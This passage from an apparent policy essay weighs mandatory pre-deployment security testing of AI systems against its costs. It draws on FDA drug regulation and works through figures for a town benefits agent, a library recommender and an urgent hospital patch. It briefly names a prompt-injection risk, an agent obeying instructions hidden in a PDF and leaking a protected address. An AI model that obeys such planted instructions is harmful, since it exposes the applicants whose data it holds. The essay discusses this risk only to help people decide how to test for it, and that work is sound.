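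The FDA replied at Senate hearings in 1973, and Seidman's *The Politics of Policy Analysis* (1977) describes the exchange. Officials said the number of truly important new drugs had stayed stable for 22 years. Peltzman later answered that "important" was highly subjective, and that an unpublished version of the FDA's list showed a significant change. The officials also said Americans lacked no valuable drug that was "known to be safe and effective". Seidman considers this close to a tautology, because the FDA counted a drug as known to be safe and effective only if the evidence was good enough for approval. In 1974 the head of the FDA's drug bureau retracted the agency's earlier statements on the subject.

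The claim that the law had serious costs therefore held up fairly well in the hearings, but it is weaker evidence against security testing. Peltzman's article leaves safety out, and it compares two systems of compulsory testing, since companies already had to show that their drugs were safe before 1962. That earlier duty kept thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects, off the American market. Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the FDA, blocked it because the company had not tested it adequately. A security test is more like showing that a drug is safe than showing that it works.

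Counting missing drugs also leaves out what people learn from the tests. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) cites the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski, who argues that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. *Peltzman Revisited* found unprecedented net benefits from the accelerated approval of vaccines in 2020. Those vaccines had still gone through large clinical trials, so this result supports faster testing but not release without tests.

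#### Two months without the agent

Delay can reverse the earlier calculation for the benefits agent. For a supplier with 250 towns as customers, a test that cost 200,000 euros was worth 500,000. Suppose the test also postpones the rollout by two months, and each month without the agent costs the towns and their applicants 300,000 euros in staff time and late payments. The burden is then:

200,000 + 2 × 300,000 = 800,000 euros

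By Hand's standard, the supplier may now skip the test, but a small change would reverse that conclusion. If each town handles 1,000 small claims a month, 300,000 euros is only 1.20 euros per claim.

However, the calculation supports shortening the test more than dropping it. If three weeks are enough, the delay costs about 210,000 euros and the total burden is 410,000, again below 500,000. If testers attack the agent while the towns are still training their staff, the test may cause no delay. Caseworkers also continue to pay claims in the meantime, so applicants have an alternative that patients waiting for a new drug may lack.

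Officials still have a reason to underestimate the harm of delay. Seidman notes that the victims of a bad drug are easy to identify, while the people a missing drug would have helped are not. The FDA's commissioner at the time could not find any congressional hearing into a failure to approve a drug. The head of the benefits office is in a similar position, because the local newspaper will report a leaked address but not a month of slow service. The release decision should therefore include an estimate of the harm caused by waiting.

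### Faults that appear only in use

Some faults are hard to find without real users. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* makes this the basis of "iterative deployment", in which a company releases gradually more capable systems and uses what it learns from each to make the next one safer. The company's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) supports this with a case in which limited internal use of a new model revealed failures that the existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, and restored limited access after improving its safeguards.

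According to the *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025), tests of a model's capabilities before deployment have limited power to predict risk, because the risk also depends on the system around the model, the scale of its use, and how people and institutions respond.

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described the general problem in 1980. Genus and Stirling explain in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that a society can still control a technology early on, but doesn't yet know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, control has become "costly and slow". A duty to test before rollout applies at the early stage, when people know least about the harms.

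However, the dilemma concerns harms that nobody can foresee, and many attacks can be foreseen. The benefits office can find out without real applicants whether its agent follows instructions hidden in a PDF. A limited release would also reveal little about a patient fraud ring, which would wait for full rollout. OpenAI itself calls tests before deployment "essential".

Collingridge's remedy was to prefer decisions that people can take in small steps and correct easily. He used "control cost" for what it takes to put a mistaken decision right. The benefits office can keep its decision easy to correct by retaining enough caseworkers and signing a short contract. If it dismisses the caseworkers in the first month, it will find the agent very hard to give up, whatever it learns. By the same standard, a model whose weights anyone can download needs especially thorough testing before release, because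 the developer can't recall the copies.

People also disagree about what a company should do when its tests are inconclusive. Fortune (2025) reports that Miles Brundage, who used to head policy research at OpenAI, thinks the company's account of iterative deployment favours releasing a model unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. The account is less one-sided than he suggests, since OpenAI says it may confine a risky model to controlled settings or trusted users. But OpenAI doesn't say how much doubt would lead it to do so, and if a company learns most about a model from its use, it can always find a reason to release it.

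### Tests written to be passed

A general rule has to define how much testing is enough, and suppliers will then aim for that amount. The easiest way to satisfy "must be tested" might be to run twenty published attacks and file the results. Applicants could then be worse off than with no rule, if a town sees the word "tested" and drops its check against tax records. *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, gives an example from medicine. A tool from the software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in internal validation but much worse in hospitals.

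Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, explain that drug companies do more than the minimum testing because the regulator sees the tests, can refuse approval, and usually wants stronger evidence than the companies would want for themselves. Companies also expect to seek approval for future products, which gives them a reason to stay on good terms with the regulator.

But this depends on conditions that drugs meet unusually well. A molecule is easy to identify, regulators know most of the harms to look for and how to measure them, and a company can hardly hide a clinical trial. Carpenter and Ezell doubt that the most advanced AI models meet these conditions. The benefits agent meets some of them. The office can identify the version it buys and knows which harms it fears, but it can't list every attack that might cause them, and the supplier may change the version every month.

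Suppliers also lose the incentive to test more if nobody else can refuse release, as will usually be the case for benefits software under the EU's AI Act. A rule that relies on self-certification therefore remains open to the objection. An outside reviewer helps, although even the FDA had to use its judgement. A statistical consultant to the agency told Seidman that none of the tests the consultant examined would pass if the FDA applied the highest standards.

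### What small suppliers can afford

*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, an essay opposing government approval of AI models, argues that big companies can hire lawyers, lobbyists and compliance staff and survive a delayed launch, while startups, university laboratories and open-source developers cannot. Drug regulation shows how much the paperwork can grow. Seidman quotes figures for the drug company Parke-Davis, which submitted 27 pages for a new product in 1938, 430 for another in 1958, and more than 72,000 for an anaesthetic in 1968. Carpenter and Ezell suspect that approval systems may depend on an industry having few companies, because regulators can't keep track of thousands.

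A new supplier of benefits agents with only five customers would pay 40,000 euros per town, or 200,000 in total, for the test that costs its large rival 800 per town. It would probably never get a sixth customer. Its five towns together can lose at most a million euros a month, so reducing the chance of that loss by one percentage point is worth only 10,000 euros. On these figures, requiring the same test from both suppliers would be far too great a burden on the small one.

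This doesn't mean small suppliers should be exempt. A woman in hiding is in as much danger if her address leaks from a startup's agent as from a market leader's. A startup, or a town acting alone, can block its agent's access to protected files and pay for a short test of whether the block works. Governments could also fund shared testing.

Replacing tests with later penalties might favour large companies even more than testing does. The AI Now Institute observes that rich technology firms often treat fines as a budget item, whereas they earn nothing from a product they can't put on the market.

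### Rivals and freely available models

A rule binds only those who obey it. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, an essay on Narayanan and Kapoor's website, applies this point to dangerous capabilities. The techniques for building AI models are well known, and models that anyone can download or rent are at most a few months behind the best, so restricting releases would delay the spread of these capabilities by at most a few months. A government that wanted more time would have to license models, restrict downloadable ones, and tighten the rules with each advance.

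How much it matters that others skip testing depends on whom the test is supposed to protect. A single careless developer can defeat an effort to keep a capability away from criminals. But when a benefits office tests an agent to protect its own applicants, the test is just as useful if a neighbouring town uses an untested one. Most of the systems covered by rule 4 are like the benefits office's.

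A supplier that tests may still lose sales to a cheaper rival that doesn't. Towns can prevent this by requiring the test in their tenders, as Puntschuh and Fetic recommend. The essay accepts that even for dangerous capabilities, good evaluations before release can help by giving defenders time to prepare. A few months may be enough to repair the flaws that a new model would otherwise help attackers exploit.

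### When the test is the danger

Testing can harm outsiders, as the incidents of 2026 showed. If a law required every organisation that deploys a capable model to attack it first, many more such tests would take place, often run by people with less experience of containment than OpenAI or AISI.

Drug testing offers a more serious example. While the FDA was keeping thalidomide off the market, the law let the company give it to doctors for research with almost no supervision. Seidman reports that 1,200 doctors received more than 2.5 million tablets and that about 20,000 patients took the drug. Ten women who had taken these tablets early in pregnancy gave birth to deformed babies. The doctors had no legal duty to tell patients that the drug was experimental.

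The thalidomide trials were called tests, but they exposed the public to the drug. Rule 4 partly avoids this problem by requiring a protected environment. The objection is therefore stronger against rules that require a test without saying where it should take place. It also suggests that the most dangerous tests should be left to a few organisations that can contain them. If nobody can contain a system well enough to test it, releasing it untested is hardly safer. OpenAI also mentions the possibility of releasing tools that an AI system has developed while keeping the system itself in a controlled setting.

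### Resilience and testing

Some researchers would put more effort into coping with harmful AI than into stopping its release. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, favour a broad range of defences and call resilience the most neglected of them. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want protection that doesn't depend on the models being safe. RAND (2026), an American research organisation, defines resilience as the ability to withstand shocks, adapt and recover, and wants it to become the central goal of AI policy.

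For the benefits office, resilience would include a daily limit on payments, a one-day hold before money leaves the account, and caseworkers who can take over. These measures are funded from the same budget as testing, and they make a test less valuable. If they cut the largest possible loss across the 250 towns from 50 million euros to 10 million, reducing the chance of that loss by one percentage point is worth 100,000 euros, half the price of the test. Considering only money, the towns could reasonably spend less on test attacks against the agent.

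Testing and resilience otherwise support each other. Somebody has to test the daily limit, or the town may discover during a fraud that it doesn't work. Failed tests also show where the office most needs a second safeguard. But resilience does little about harm that nobody can undo, such as the leak of a protected address. It can therefore replace much of the testing where losses are financial and recoverable, but not where the agent can reach those addresses.

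### Four versions of the rule

The objections weaken some versions of the rule more than others. The table shows how four versions apply to the benefits agent and two new cases, a library's book recommender and an urgent security patch.

A library's program recommends books according to how often people borrow them, and the worst likely attack on it is an author borrowing their own novel on ten cards. A patch repairs a flaw in a hospital's infusion pumps that attackers are already exploiting, but fully testing the patch would take two weeks.

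| Version | Book recommender | Benefits agent | Urgent patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute: no rollout without a full security test | Hire attackers to test a list of novels | Test first | Leave the pumps exposed for two weeks |
| Proportionate: the greater the possible harm, the more testing | Check which data it can read, then use it | Test thoroughly, unless only money counts | Test at length, unless the harm of waiting also counts |
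| Staged: each increase in reach depends on the results so far | Start in one branch | Start with 50 claims, perhaps without a test | Start with one ward and finish within hours |
| Presumption: no rollout without a test, unless written reasons justify it | Write a one-line note | Test first, unless the office accepts its own excuses | Install now, record why, and finish the test later |

The absolute version is merely wasteful for the library but unacceptable for the hospital. Suppose attackers break into 1% of unpatched hospitals each day. Over two weeks, the chance of a break-in at this hospital is:

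1 − 0.99^14 ≈ 0.13

Suppose also that the untested patch has a 2% chance of stopping the pumps. An hour's trial on a spare pump would probably reveal most such faults, so waiting for the full test is much more dangerous than installing the patch after the trial. A defender of the absolute version could count the hour's trial as a test, but the rule would then need a standard for when an hour is enough, which would make it the proportionate version.

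The proportionate version requires the wrong amount of testing when people misjudge the harm. A single town that counts only money would conclude that its benefits agent justifies 2,000 euros of testing, which leaves out the danger to the woman in hiding. The library's program also needs more testing if it reads individual borrowing records, because an attacker might then learn that somebody has borrowed three books about leaving a violent marriage. A librarian who judged the program by its purpose would never think to check whether it reads those records. For the patch, the rule works only if people compare the danger of keeping the old version with the danger of installing the new one. If they consider only what a faulty patch could do, they will require the longest test for the pumps, because a fault there could kill someone.

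A staged rollout suits the patch, as the CrowdStrike case suggests, provided that the stages last hours rather than weeks. For the benefits agent, staging alone is unacceptable. Starting with 50 claims limits how many people the office exposes but not how badly it can hurt them, and the woman in hiding could be among the first 50. Under this rule, the office would use real applicants to find faults that testers could have found with invented ones.

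The presumption handles the patch best, because the hospital can explain in a few lines why waiting is worse. Its weakness is that plausible reasons are easy to write. If the benefits office judges its own reasons, as American federal agencies do when they grant themselves waivers, it could excuse almost any release of the agent by writing "the supplier has tested the model" or "applicants are waiting". Publishing the reasons and letting others challenge them would help. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that opposes FDA-style approval for AI, says the White House's handling of new models in 2026 lacked safeguards such as public reasoning and a chance to appeal.

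The four narrower versions have different weaknesses, so a rule that combines them can avoid most of these objections. It would require a test in a protected environment before the system reaches any real person. The test's depth would depend on what the system can access and how much harm a delay would cause. Rollout would then happen in stages. A project could postpone part of the test only if it gave written reasons, waiting would expose people to greater harm than release, someone outside the project agreed, and the permission expired on a fixed date.

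Under this rule, a librarian would spend an hour checking what the recommender can read. The hospital would try the patch on a spare pump, install it ward by ward that afternoon, and have two weeks to complete the test. The benefits office could not use the exception to skip its test, because its caseworkers can keep paying claims while the testers work.
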